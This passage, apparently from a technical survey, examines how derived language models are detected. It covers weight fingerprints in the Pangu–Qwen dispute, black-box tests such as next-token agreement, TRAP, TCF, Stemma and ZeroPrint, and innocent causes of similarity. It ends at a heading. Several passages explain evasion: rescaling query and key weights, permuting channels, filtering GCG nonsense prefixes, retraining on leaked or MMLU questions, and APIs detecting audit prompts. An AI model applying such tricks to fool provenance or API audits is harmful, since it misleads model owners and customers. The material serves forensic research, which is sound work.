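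HonestAGI was not very open about itself either. Its paper lists six names and an Outlook address but no institution. The Decoder calls the analysis anonymous and reports that it later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survives. The paper is also careless in places. It puts Pangu's training at 13 trillion tokens in one section and 15 trillion in another, and it says the model's core contributors "are probably aware of their misconduct", which nobody could learn from the weights. The measurement could still be right, and anyone could repeat it because both companies had published their weights.

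### The standard-deviation fingerprint

The attention part of each layer has four main weight matrices, known as the query, key, value and output matrices. HonestAGI's method starts by taking the standard deviation of all the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread. For one type of matrix M, layer l gives the value

σₗ = std(Mₗ)

A model with 48 layers therefore gives four lists of 48 numbers, one list for each type of matrix. The next step subtracts each list's mean and divides by the list's own standard deviation, so that models with larger or smaller weights overall become comparable. The similarity of models A and B is then the correlation between their normalised lists,

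ρ = (1/L) Σ ŝₗ(A) · ŝₗ(B)

where ŝₗ is the normalised value for layer l and L is the number of layers. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall exactly in step and near 0 if they have nothing in common. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its list to the length of the other by interpolation. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B both have 48 layers, so this was unnecessary.

Yoon and colleagues chose the attention matrices because upcycling turns the MLP into many experts but can leave attention unchanged. The fingerprint also resists disguise. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns does not change its standard deviation, and rotating the matrix barely changes it, because the weights average close to zero.

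A thief who knew about the method could still defeat it easily. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so doubling a layer's query weights and halving its key weights leaves the model's answers unchanged but alters that layer's value in both lists. Using a different factor in every layer would distort the whole pattern, and the normalisation would not correct this because it removes only a factor shared by all layers.

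The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927: 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, though pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The MLP weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also followed similar patterns, while those of Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, clearly differed.

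Yoon and colleagues then checked the method on models whose parents are publicly known. These were Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B, two community fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fine-tunes' curves nearly matched their parents', and the upcycled model's curve was still very similar to its parent's. The upcycled model is the closest parallel to HonestAGI's allegation about Pangu.

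None of these models is known to have had anything like 13 trillion tokens of further training, so they do not show that the fingerprint would survive that much. As proof that it would, the paper cites Pangu's own match with Qwen. This argument is circular, because the match is evidence of survival only if Pangu came from Qwen.

### How unusual is a score of 0.927?

HonestAGI did not estimate how often independent models reach such a score. Its paper mentions p-values for the correlations, but the usual p-value for a correlation tests whether two lists are completely unrelated and treats every layer as a separate observation. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads, and independent models can show similar trends from the first layer to the last, so two models may produce a low p-value without sharing any weights.

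A year later Chen and colleagues used the same statistic as a baseline for their own method, so their results can be used to check it. They scored 27 independent pairs drawn from eight models, pairs from the same series, and fine-tunes paired with their parents, but they did not test Pangu. The table compares some of their scores with HonestAGI's figure for Pangu.

| Pair | Relationship | Score |
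|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version | fine-tune | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | fine-tune | 0.999 |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | same series, no shared weights | 0.984 |
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | independent | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | independent | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B | independent | 0.931 |
| **Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B** | **disputed** | **0.927** |
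| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | independent | 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B | independent | 0.482 |

Five of the 27 independent pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen. The scores depend heavily on the models' designs. Every pair that included Gemma or Falcon, whose architectures differ more from the rest, scored below 0.78. The other 14 pairs, including all five that scored higher than Pangu and Qwen, come from six models with designs close to Llama's. Pairs with similar designs are the fairer comparison because Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have the same number of layers, channels and attention heads.

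The two papers may use slightly different scales. Chen and colleagues plot their scores from 0 to 1, whereas a correlation can run from −1 to 1. If the figures in the table have already been converted to a 0-to-1 scale, the equivalent of Pangu's 0.927 would be about 0.964. That is higher than the scores for all 27 independent pairs but still lower than the score for the two sizes of Llama 2, which Meta trained separately.

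This does not conflict with the statistic's excellent result on the LeaFBench benchmark, an AUC of 0.995, because an AUC does not specify a threshold for separating related pairs from unrelated ones. In Chen and colleagues' data every fine-tune scored at least 0.997, so a threshold of 0.99 would separate the fine-tunes from all the other pairs, but it would classify Pangu as independent. A threshold low enough to catch Pangu would also have flagged several innocent models. LeaFBench contains no upcycled models, so it cannot be used to choose a threshold for them.

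A score of 0.927 was thus a good reason to look more closely at Pangu, especially since 13 trillion tokens of further training might well lower the score of a real descendant. But it was too weak as evidence to justify a public accusation of plagiarism.

### The retest with MDIR

*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Ruichong Zhang, 2025), the first version of the MDIR paper, tested the same pair in August 2025. MDIR compares individual channels, whereas HonestAGI's method reduces each matrix to one number. Two models that merely have similar designs and training are therefore far less likely to match under MDIR.

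According to Huawei's report, the company used its own tokenizer, with 153,376 tokens compared with Qwen's 151,665. The two vocabularies share 101,486 tokens, and Zhang used their embeddings to calculate the trace, which is MDIR's measure of how well the channels line up. The trace was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120, and for models this wide, values from about 278 are significant. The reported p-value was 10 to the power of minus 3,222,373.

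Zhang cautions that the true p-value is probably much larger than the reported one because of rounding errors, though still highly significant. Half the reported trace would still be about seven times the level needed for significance.

The same paper also tests documented cases of upcycling. Its p-values imply a trace of about 63% of the maximum for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and its parent, and about 9% for Qwen2-57B-A14B and Qwen2-7B. The trace for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B is 75%, so by this measure Pangu is closer to Qwen2.5-14B than either upcycled model is to the one that Alibaba says it came from. MDIR found no significant match between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are independent but have similar designs.

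Zhang also found the match outside the embedding table, in the attention matrices and in the shared experts, the parts of Pangu's MLPs that run for every token. This makes it hard to argue that Huawei borrowed only the embedding table and trained the rest itself.

Pangu's channels also appear to be in a different order from Qwen's. MDIR's plots show a clear diagonal line for related models whose channels have not been reordered. Zhang describes Pangu's plot as faint dots on a nearly white background, which is the pattern produced when channels match one to one but in scrambled order. Training does not cause this, so somebody would have had to reorder them. Zhang lists the case under "comprehensive obfuscation", but the plots cannot show who reordered the channels or why. Reordering would not have affected HonestAGI's statistic, which may explain how such a crude method detected the connection.

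### What remains in dispute

Zhang's result is strong evidence that the two models share weights, and it contradicts Huawei's statement that it trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch. Zhang infers that Pangu derives from Qwen2.5-14B, and not the reverse, because Alibaba published Qwen about nine months before Huawei released Pangu. Both could in principle derive from a third model, but nobody has named a candidate. A second team could easily check the match, because the weights are public and the AWM test from Zeng and colleagues is fast and works on upcycled models.

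It is less clear how much of Pangu is Huawei's own work. The company might have started from Qwen's weights and then trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with its Ascend chips, in which case the technical report would be right about the amount of training and the hardware but leave out the starting point. Or it might have trained the model for much less time than it says. The remaining similarity to Qwen is not enough to tell which happened, because it depends on the learning rate and other settings as well as the number of tokens.

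Even the matching dimensions have two possible explanations. One is upcycling, which is simplest when the new model keeps the old one's layers, channels and attention heads. The other comes from Huawei's report, which says engineers chose the dimensions by simulating many candidate designs on Ascend hardware, with between 40 and 64 layers and between 4,096 and 8,192 channels. Such a search could explain why two models have the same shape, but not why thousands of their channels match one to one.

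In its July statement, the Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by continuing to train another model, but press reports of the statement mention no measurements or training records to support this. Huawei should have better evidence than any outsider, because developers normally save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The earliest copies should match Qwen2.5-14B even more closely than the finished model does if Huawei started from Qwen, and should show no match if it started from random weights.

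## How are derived models recognised from their answers alone?

Anyone could compare Pangu Pro MoE with Qwen because Huawei had published the weights. When a company offers its model only through an API, an investigator has to work from the text it returns. That text varies from one request to the next, and a system prompt (instructions that the operator puts before every conversation) can change it greatly even though the weights stay the same.

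### Is the API serving the model it names?

It is easier to check whether a service runs the model it claims to run than whether one model was derived from another. A reseller that charges for a large model can save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantised one, and the customer may never notice. The investigator can often compare the reseller's answers with those from a trustworthy reference, such as the published weights or the developer's own API.

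Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample test. The investigator sends the same prompts many times to the API and to the reference, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. Their preferred measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. If k(a, b) is the similarity of two answers, x and x′ are answers from the API, and y and y′ are answers from the reference, then

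MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the API runs the reference model, its answers resemble the reference's answers as much as they resemble each other, and the test statistic is close to zero. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels "API" and "reference" among the answers to each prompt, gives the p-value. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models, and 11 of the endpoints gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights. Quantisation or a software fault can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch does not prove fraud.

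A dishonest provider could recognise the repeated prompts and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2026) avoids this by taking only one answer per prompt. The investigator scores the answer with an authentic copy of the model and notes where the answer ranks among the copy's own. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

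*KBF* (2026), by Fang, Feng and colleagues, instead looks at how stable a model's responses are near the edge of its knowledge. It cites audits of "shadow APIs" that misstate which model they sell, and of gateways that send only some requests to the model the customer chose. Partial substitution is much harder to detect than full substitution. If a gateway diverts one request in ten, the difference in the answers is a tenth as large, and the investigator needs roughly a hundred times as many samples to see it.

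Other methods start from a catalogue of known models. With LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025), the investigator asks eight fixed questions, and a trained neural network turns the answers into a list of numbers to compare with those in the catalogue. *FLIPS* (2026) considers a regulator who wants to know which instance of a model is running. With 32 queries, it identified the right instance out of 237, derived from 25 models, 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a blind guess. It assumes that the operator is honest and does not try to detect the test.

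An identity test cannot show whether one model was derived from another. A fine-tuned model should answer differently from its source, so the test will correctly report that the two are not the same, even though one is derived from the other.

### Counting matching next words

Nikolić and colleagues designed a test for derivation that compares only the next token. The investigator gives two models the start of a sentence, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and checks whether they continue it with the same token. The researchers had five commercial language models write the prompts, which are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words with no obvious continuation. A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly any model would continue it with "be".

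For T prompts, the agreement rate between the alleged parent and the suspect is

μ = (number of prompts on which both give the same token) / T

This rate means little by itself, because two models can agree often without one being derived from the other. In one of the paper's benchmarks, pairs of small pretrained models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, and the large and medium versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained separately, agreed on 64%. The investigator therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models. The controls should be as similar as possible to the alleged parent in purpose and ability, but must clearly not be ancestors of the suspect.

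There is one hypothesis test per control. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the alleged parent no more often than with that control, whose agreement rate is μᵢ. A z-test compares the two rates. In its usual form, with p̄ as the average of the two,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / T)

Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 620 and with the closest control on 480. Then p̄ is 0.55, the denominator is 0.02225, and z is 0.14 / 0.02225, or 6.29. The probability of a value that high by chance is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. (A common variant of the formula, which does not average the two rates, gives 6.36 and 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.)

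Running several tests raises the risk that one will pass by chance, and the Holm–Bonferroni correction compensates for this. With ten controls, the lowest of the ten p-values must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the highest. The tester declares the suspect derived only if all ten pass. The closest control always has the highest p-value, and in the example even that one is far below the strictest limit of 0.005. With the alleged parent, 517 matches would have been enough, provided the other controls had far fewer.

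The z-test assumes the two rates come from separate sets of prompts, but both come from the same 1,000. Some prompts are easier to agree on than others, so the two counts tend to rise and fall together. The formula therefore probably overstates the noise, which makes the test slightly too likely to miss a real difference.

A much bigger limitation is that the p-value only rules out luck in the choice of prompts. It shows that the suspect resembles the alleged parent more than it resembles any of the controls, which can also happen when two developers train on similar data. The paper's results hint at this. On the benchmark of small models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall (the share of derived models that the tester found) from 56% to 77%, but lowered precision (the share of positive results that were correct) from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the tester picks up fainter similarities,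 some of which have nothing to do with derivation.

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the tester on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. When the tester had to pick the right parent from all the pretrained models in the benchmark, using 3,000 prompts per model, its precision was 90–95% and its recall was 80–90%. Precision was close to 100% when the investigator named one suspected parent in advance, but the false suspects in that experiment were non-parents chosen at random. A real accuser usually suspects a model because it already resembles theirs, so mistakes should be more common in practice.

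The labels behind these figures are also imperfect. For the smaller models, the researchers inferred some family relationships from names, descriptions and similar weights. Their list of pretrained models includes both Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B, although Sailor's developers made it by continuing to train Qwen1.5. The two models agreed on 61% of prompts.

The result depends heavily on which models are used as controls. With four randomly chosen controls instead of all 57, precision on the small models fell below 10%. If every control is a general-purpose model, two unrelated coding models will look like parent and child. An opponent can therefore challenge the result by proposing a better control, so the investigator should look for one first.

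These results all assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. A company that knew about the test could add noise to its model's outputs, and Nikolić and colleagues leave that problem to others. The method can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Chat software wraps the user's text in a template, often with a default system prompt, so a chat model may reply to an unfinished sentence instead of continuing it. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) scored 770 pairs of models by their agreement rate, without the controls. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received the raw text, but 0.556, little better than guessing, when the chat models received it in their usual templates.

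### Questions built from the source model

The owner's biggest advantage is full access to the source model. Instead of using random prompts, which don't exploit that access, the owner can search for questions that the source answers in an unusual way and check whether the suspect model answers them the same way. Unlike planting marks, this doesn't require altering the source model.

TRAP, by Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), is an early example. It adds a string of nonsense to a request and improves the string with an algorithm called GCG. GCG uses the source model's gradients, which indicate how each change would affect the output, to swap tokens repeatedly until the model replies with an answer the owner picked at random beforehand. An unrelated model is unlikely to give that answer, but a fine-tuned copy may not give it either, because the strings are meant to work on one exact model.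 TRAP is therefore better suited to identifying a particular model than to recognising models derived from it.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, adapt the idea to find descendants. Their method, TCF, uses multiple-choice questions, so that the investigator only has to read a letter from A to D and not compare free text. The owner notes the source's normal answer to a question, picks another answer that the source considers very unlikely, and uses GCG to find a nonsense prefix that makes the source choose it. If q is the probability of this target answer, its log-odds are L = log(q / (1 − q)), and the strength of the prompt is

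Γ = min(L with the prefix, −L without it)

If the prefix raises the target's probability from 2% to 95%, the two values are 2.94 and 3.89, so Γ is the smaller, 2.94. Taking the minimum means that Γ is large only when the target is unlikely without the prefix and likely with it. The search stops as soon as Γ reaches a set level, because the strongest prefixes also began to push unrelated models towards the target.

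The investigator sends 20 such prompts to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the target answer. The table shows the average share of prompts that produced the target answer.

| Source model | Source itself | Derived models | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60% | 43% | 16% |

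In the main evaluation, the AUC was 1.000 for three of the sources and 0.944 for Llama 3, where a typical descendant scored about nine hits out of 20 and a typical unrelated model about six. TRAP's average AUC on the same task was 0.793. The three sources with a perfect AUC each had only eight or nine independent models for comparison, so a threshold that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 30%.

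A trial through OpenRouter, a commercial service that resells access to many models, shows why the threshold is a problem. The source, Llama 3 8B Instruct, gave the target answer 29% of the time, compared with 0% to 12% for three unrelated models. But in the laboratory, independent models also averaged 29% when tested against the base version of Llama 3. A threshold based on that average might have missed the source itself. TRAP did better in this trial, with 45% for the source and zero for the others, as one would expect when testing whether two models are the same.

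TCF still worked after most of the changes that Wu and colleagues tried. Its AUC stayed above 0.91 at every sampling temperature (a setting for how random the answers are). After a merge, its AUC was 1.0 at every mixing ratio, whereas TRAP's fell to chance. The merge was an easy test, however, because it combined the base version of Qwen3-1.7B with the chat version that Alibaba had made from it. TCF also responds to distillation. A Llama 2 model's score rose from 0.31 to 0.88 after it was trained on 2,472 of Mistral's answers, although it received none of Mistral's weights. A high score may therefore mean either that a model was built from another model's weights or that it was trained on that model's answers.

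A provider can easily filter out nonsense prefixes. Scattering the nonsense through the question makes it less conspicuous, and also helps when some of the prompts leak. Wu and colleagues simulated a thief who had half of the prompts and trained the model to stop giving the target answers to them. This training could completely remove the target answers to the leaked prompts, but when the nonsense was in eight separate places, the model still gave the target answer to at least 80% of the other prompts.

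The Stemma method recognises derived models without using nonsense examples, by looking for natural mistakes they share with their source. A peculiar wrong answer is better evidence of ancestry than a correct one, which most good models give. The method takes its name from the work of manuscript scholars, who trace the errors that scribes passed on to find out which copy came from which.

The owner asks the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with its four options in four different orders. A question is useful if the source chooses the same wrong option by a clear margin wherever that option appears, and if an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. The 40 best questions, in four orders each, give 160 answers to compare. When the source was Qwen2.5-7B, the developer's own chat version made the same choice as the source on 39 of the 40 questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B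 did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the chat version matched the source on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven groups, each made up of a pretrained model and its descendants, including fine-tunes, merges, quantised models and models trained further on a teacher's answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs. In a separate test, they kept the weights fixed and changed the system prompt, the sampling settings or the supply of outside documents, and Stemma found 93.5%. Building the questions requires the source model's probabilities but not its gradients. It takes under five minutes, whereas TCF needed about 20 minutes for each of its 20 prompts on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

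Stemma's weak point is that its questions come from MMLU, a public exam. A thief who knew this could retrain the model on MMLU to change its mistakes. Private questions would be safer, if the owner can write enough of them.

### Measuring how answers change

An owner can use ZeroPrint even with only API access to both the source and the suspect model. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that the way a model's output changes with its input reveals more about the weights than the output itself, because many steps inside the model discard information. They prove this only for a single artificial neuron, under simplifying assumptions.

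ZeroPrint starts with two pieces of unfinished code and makes four variants of each by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. The investigator sends all ten prompts 20 times and turns every prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A regression then estimates a matrix J for which

change in answer ≈ J × change in prompt

The score is the correlation between the two models' matrices. J has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 entries, and four variants of a prompt can determine very few of them, so the estimate is rough. Using 14 variants instead of four raised the AUC on LeaFBench from 0.720 to 0.778. *SetPrint* (2026), a newer method, also compares changes in the responses, but it alters the prompts by swapping neighbouring letters.

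An owner who has the source model's weights can also measure how probable the suspect's answers are under the source. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, give the suspect ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and logic, then calculate the probability of each token of its answers under the source and under three unrelated reference models. A small neural network compares the patterns. The suspect counts as derived if it is close to the source and closer to it than to the references. The answers need only be typical of the source, so their wording can differ every time.

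With twenty queries, the method reached AUCs between 0.82 and 1.00 on six source models. At a false-positive rate of 3%, it found all the descendants of Qwen2.5-7B but only 54% of those of Llama 3.1 8B. New system prompts and quantisation had little effect on the scores. Fine-tuning lowered them, and merging made the source harder to distinguish from the references, since part of a merged model's behaviour comes from the other model used in the merge.

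### How the black-box tests compare

The table shows results on LeaFBench alongside results on Stemma's 770 pairs with the models' usual chat templates. Shao and colleagues obtained the LeaFBench results with at most 200 queries per model. SEF, a simple method from their paper introducing LeaFBench, compares numerical representations of the two models' answers.

| Method | Needed from the source | AUC, LeaFBench | Found at 1% false positives, LeaFBench | AUC, Stemma's pairs | Found at 1% false positives, Stemma's pairs |
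|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEF | answers | 0.581 | 28.2% | not reported | not reported |
| LLMmap | answers | 0.632 | 25.3% | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| Model equality testing | answers | 0.661 | 32.9% | not reported | not reported |
| TRAP | gradients | 0.712 | 22.7% | not reported | not reported |
| ZeroPrint | answers | 0.720 | 36.6% | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| Agreement rate without controls | answers | not reported | not reported | 0.556 | 19.4% |
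| Stemma | probabilities | not reported | not reported | 0.967 | 87.8% |

On LeaFBench, even the best of these methods misses nearly two-thirds of the derived models at a false-positive rate of 1%, whereas MDIR, which has access to the weights, found them all. The figures for model equality testing are consistent with its being designed to detect identical models rather than derived ones. A test that recognised 33% of related pairs and could not tell the rest from unrelated pairs would have an AUC of about 0.66, and the pairs it recognised would presumably be those in which the derived model had hardly changed.

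Stemma's result is far better than the others, but it comes from a benchmark that Stemma's own inventors built. Testing Stemma on LeaFBench would give a fairer comparison. The 672 unrelated pairs behind its false-positive rate also come from only 56 models, so they are not independent.

Even if the false-positive rate is right, a search can produce many false matches. Suppose an owner uses Stemma to screen 1,000 models, ten of which descend from theirs. The test should find about nine of the ten but also flag about ten of the other 990, so more than half of the flagged models would be false matches. With ZeroPrint's results on LeaFBench, the same search would flag about 14 models, about four of them descendants.

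## Why is similar behaviour not proof of derivation?

An owner who screens a thousand models with a black-box test will flag some that were not derived from the owner's model. Some of these false matches come from test errors, which a more accurate test would reduce. Others can occur because models with different origins can behave almost identically. The test shows what text a model produces for a given input, but not where its weights came from, so an investigator who has shown that two models behave alike still has to explain why.

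Zhang and Goldstein call similar output homogeneity and a shared origin of the weights homology, and they point out that homogeneity can occur without homology. Even identical output would not determine the weights, because language models have so many weights that a great many different settings give exactly the same answers. For example, shuffling a model's hidden units, which complicates tests on weights, leaves its answers unchanged.

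Bayes' rule shows how much a match is worth. Let D be derivation, and let h₁, h₂ and so on be the innocent histories that the suspect might have instead. Then

odds of D after the match = odds of D before it × P(match | D) / Σ P(match | hᵢ) · P(hᵢ | not D)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It is large only if even slightly plausible innocent histories would rarely produce such a match. A p-value calculated over a set of prompts rules out only luck in the choice of prompts.

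### Innocent reasons for a match

Shared training data is the best documented of the other causes of similar behaviour. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained two 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models in separate runs, the first on a large text collection called the Pile and the second on the same collection with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave passages from the Pile to the first model and several others, and counted how often each of the others chose the same next token as the first.

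| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Derived from it? | Same next token |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on general instructions | yes | 82.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed | no | 79.8% |
| Fine-tune on software documentation | yes | 77.1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-2, the closest of ten control models | no | 64.5% |

The independent twin is closer to Pythia 1.4B than one of that model's real descendants is. With those ten controls, the next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues would give the twin a p-value of about 0.00001 and wrongly identify it as derived from Pythia 1.4B. This comparison is a little unfair because both Pythia models had trained on the passages, whereas the test normally uses freshly written prompts. Still, Nikolić and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may cause false positives.

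Kuditipudi and colleagues found a second case in the published results of ProFLingo, a method by Jin and colleagues that uses specially built prompts. Versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B, which Kuditipudi and colleagues describe as independent, matched on 70% of the prompts. No fine-tune of version 0.1 scored as high. Jin and colleagues account for this by calling models from one developer "related", a weaker claim than derivation.

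Results from Wu and colleagues show the same reversal when Llama 3 8B is the source. An Italian fine-tune of that model scored 0.30 on their test, TCF, while four of the nine independent models scored 0.35. Three other black-box fingerprints (TRAP, ProFLingo and ZeroPrint) also gave at least one independent model a higher score than the Italian one. On each of these four tests, any threshold low enough to flag the Italian model as derived would also flag at least one independent model.

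Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third. If two start-ups fine-tune their models on answers from the same commercial chatbot, both models may pick up its phrases and some of its mistakes, even though neither start-up used the other's work. A few thousand answers can be enough, as they were for the Llama 2 model trained on Mistral's answers. This can also happen by accident, because people post chatbots' answers all over the web, and a developer who collects web pages for training will collect some of those answers too.

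A common ancestor is harder to rule out, because the weights really are related. Suppose two companies each fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, and one notices that the other's model behaves like its own. Both a black-box test and a test on the weights will confirm the resemblance, even though neither company took anything from the other. The investigator can account for this by including the ancestor among the controls, but only if they know which model it is.

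A match also does not show which model came first, because each model matches the other equally. Release dates help somewhat, but a company may train a model long before publishing it, or never publish it.

Finally, good models agree because they are right, so the Stemma method looks for shared mistakes instead. But two models can also share a mistake without one being derived from the other. If a popular website gives the wrong date for a battle, any model trained on that page may repeat it.

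### How alike are open-ended answers?

Different models can also give similar answers to creative requests, which have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. They turned the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

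DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, scored 0.81. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced exactly the same nine-word motto for a social-media page about success and wealth, but this example is weaker because they could easily share training data or even weights. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination by machine-written text as possible causes of the overall pattern, but they did not establish any cause.

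Whether 0.81 is surprising depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to *different* requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. From the original answers, they picked pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

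Some of the effect survived, as the original same-request pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But the example shows how much a forensic result can depend on the baseline. Practically any two chatbots look related when the baseline is answers to unrelated requests, and much of that apparent relationship disappears when the baseline is different ideas on the same subject.

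Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may simply have learned a human habit. To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues asked a small group of paid online workers for a metaphor too, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

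An obscure ability that two models share is better evidence of derivation than a common metaphor. When people accused the makers of Llama3-V of copying MiniCPM, part of the evidence, as Zhang and Goldstein recall, came from testing the model on rare oracle bone inscriptions, an early form of Chinese writing. Few independent developers would have taught a model to read them, so the match would be unlikely if the model had been developed independently. But such a match doesn't show whether a developer copied the weights or trained on the other model's answers, and it loses its value as evidence once the owner's test questions become public.

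### Models that give the wrong name

Chatbots sometimes name a rival company when users ask who made them. This error is common, so screenshots of it don't prove theft, though people share them as proof. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named different companies depending on how the question was worded. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which doesn't help trace the model's origin.

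Models that misidentify themselves most often name the companies whose chatbots people write about most and whose answers appear most often in training data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a similar confusion, in which a model sends users to another company's API or documentation, and typically attributes it to general training data that contains many references to popular services. A wrong name may therefore result from distillation or simply from training on web pages about ChatGPT.

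A model's answer about who developed it can still be a clue to its origin. TNG Technology Consulting, a German company whose model named DeepSeek, is known for merging DeepSeek's models, so the answer may be right about the ancestry. Naming a little-known developer would be a stronger clue, because the model would have had few other places on the web to learn the name. A model that names the right developer may still be derived from someone else's model, because an operator can supply the name in one line of the system prompt.

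Newer models may misidentify themselves less often. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave the correct family name in 314 of 320 trials. All four came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose names a model is likely to know anyway, so the result may not apply to models from smaller developers. In one of the few failures, OpenAI's o4-mini called itself Claude Instant, an Anthropic model, but this does not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic's weights.

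### What a positive result is worth

The probability that a flagged model is derived depends on the odds before the test as well as on the test's accuracy. When an owner searches 1,000 models of which ten are derived, as in the Stemma example, the odds start at 10 to 990. Suppose the test finds 85% of derived models, the middle of the range that Nikolić and colleagues reported, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it will flag 8.5 derived models and 9.9 independent ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.01 = 85, which raises the odds to 0.86 to 1, or a 46% probability that a flagged model is derived.

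Now suppose the owner tests only one model, because a former employee of the other company has reported the copying, and the odds before the test are even. The same positive result raises the probability of copying to 85/86, or almost 99%. That figure depends heavily on the employee's report, so the case is weaker if the report is unreliable.

An owner without such a report might run a second black-box test on the 18 or so flagged models. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about seven derived models and only 0.1 false matches would remain. That is unlikely in practice, because if the first test flagged a model that was trained on the same data as the source for that reason, the second test will probably flag it too. In the worst case, all 9.9 false matches remain.

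The 1% figure is an average over many models, most of which may have little in common with the source. The chance of a false positive could be far higher for a model trained on nearly the same data, as it was for the Pythia twin. Owners are also most likely to suspect models of this kind.

### Why control models can't cover everything

Each control model represents one or a few of the ways a model can be trained without being derived from the one in question. In the Pythia example, the ten controls did not include another model of similar size trained on the Pile, although the selection seems fair because it included models by Meta, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba.

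Anyone can see that gap because EleutherAI published its data, but commercial developers mostly keep theirs secret. An outsider comparing two commercial models therefore can't tell which control is missing, and may not be able to obtain it. The ideal control would be a new model trained exactly as the developer claims to have trained the suspect model, but from different random initial weights. Training it would cost about as much as training the suspect model did, and the developer would have to hand over its data and code.

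Adding more control models helps up to a point, but it also raises the risk of including one that is secretly derived from the source. That model will behave like a real copy because both inherited their behaviour from the source, so the copy will no longer stand out from the controls and the test may miss it.

Controls can therefore refute particular explanations, such as "all coding models answer like this", but they can't show that no other explanation exists. A test avoids this problem if it relies on something the source's developer chose at random, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples, because a model that wasn't derived from the source would match that choice only by luck.

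### Accusers who cheat

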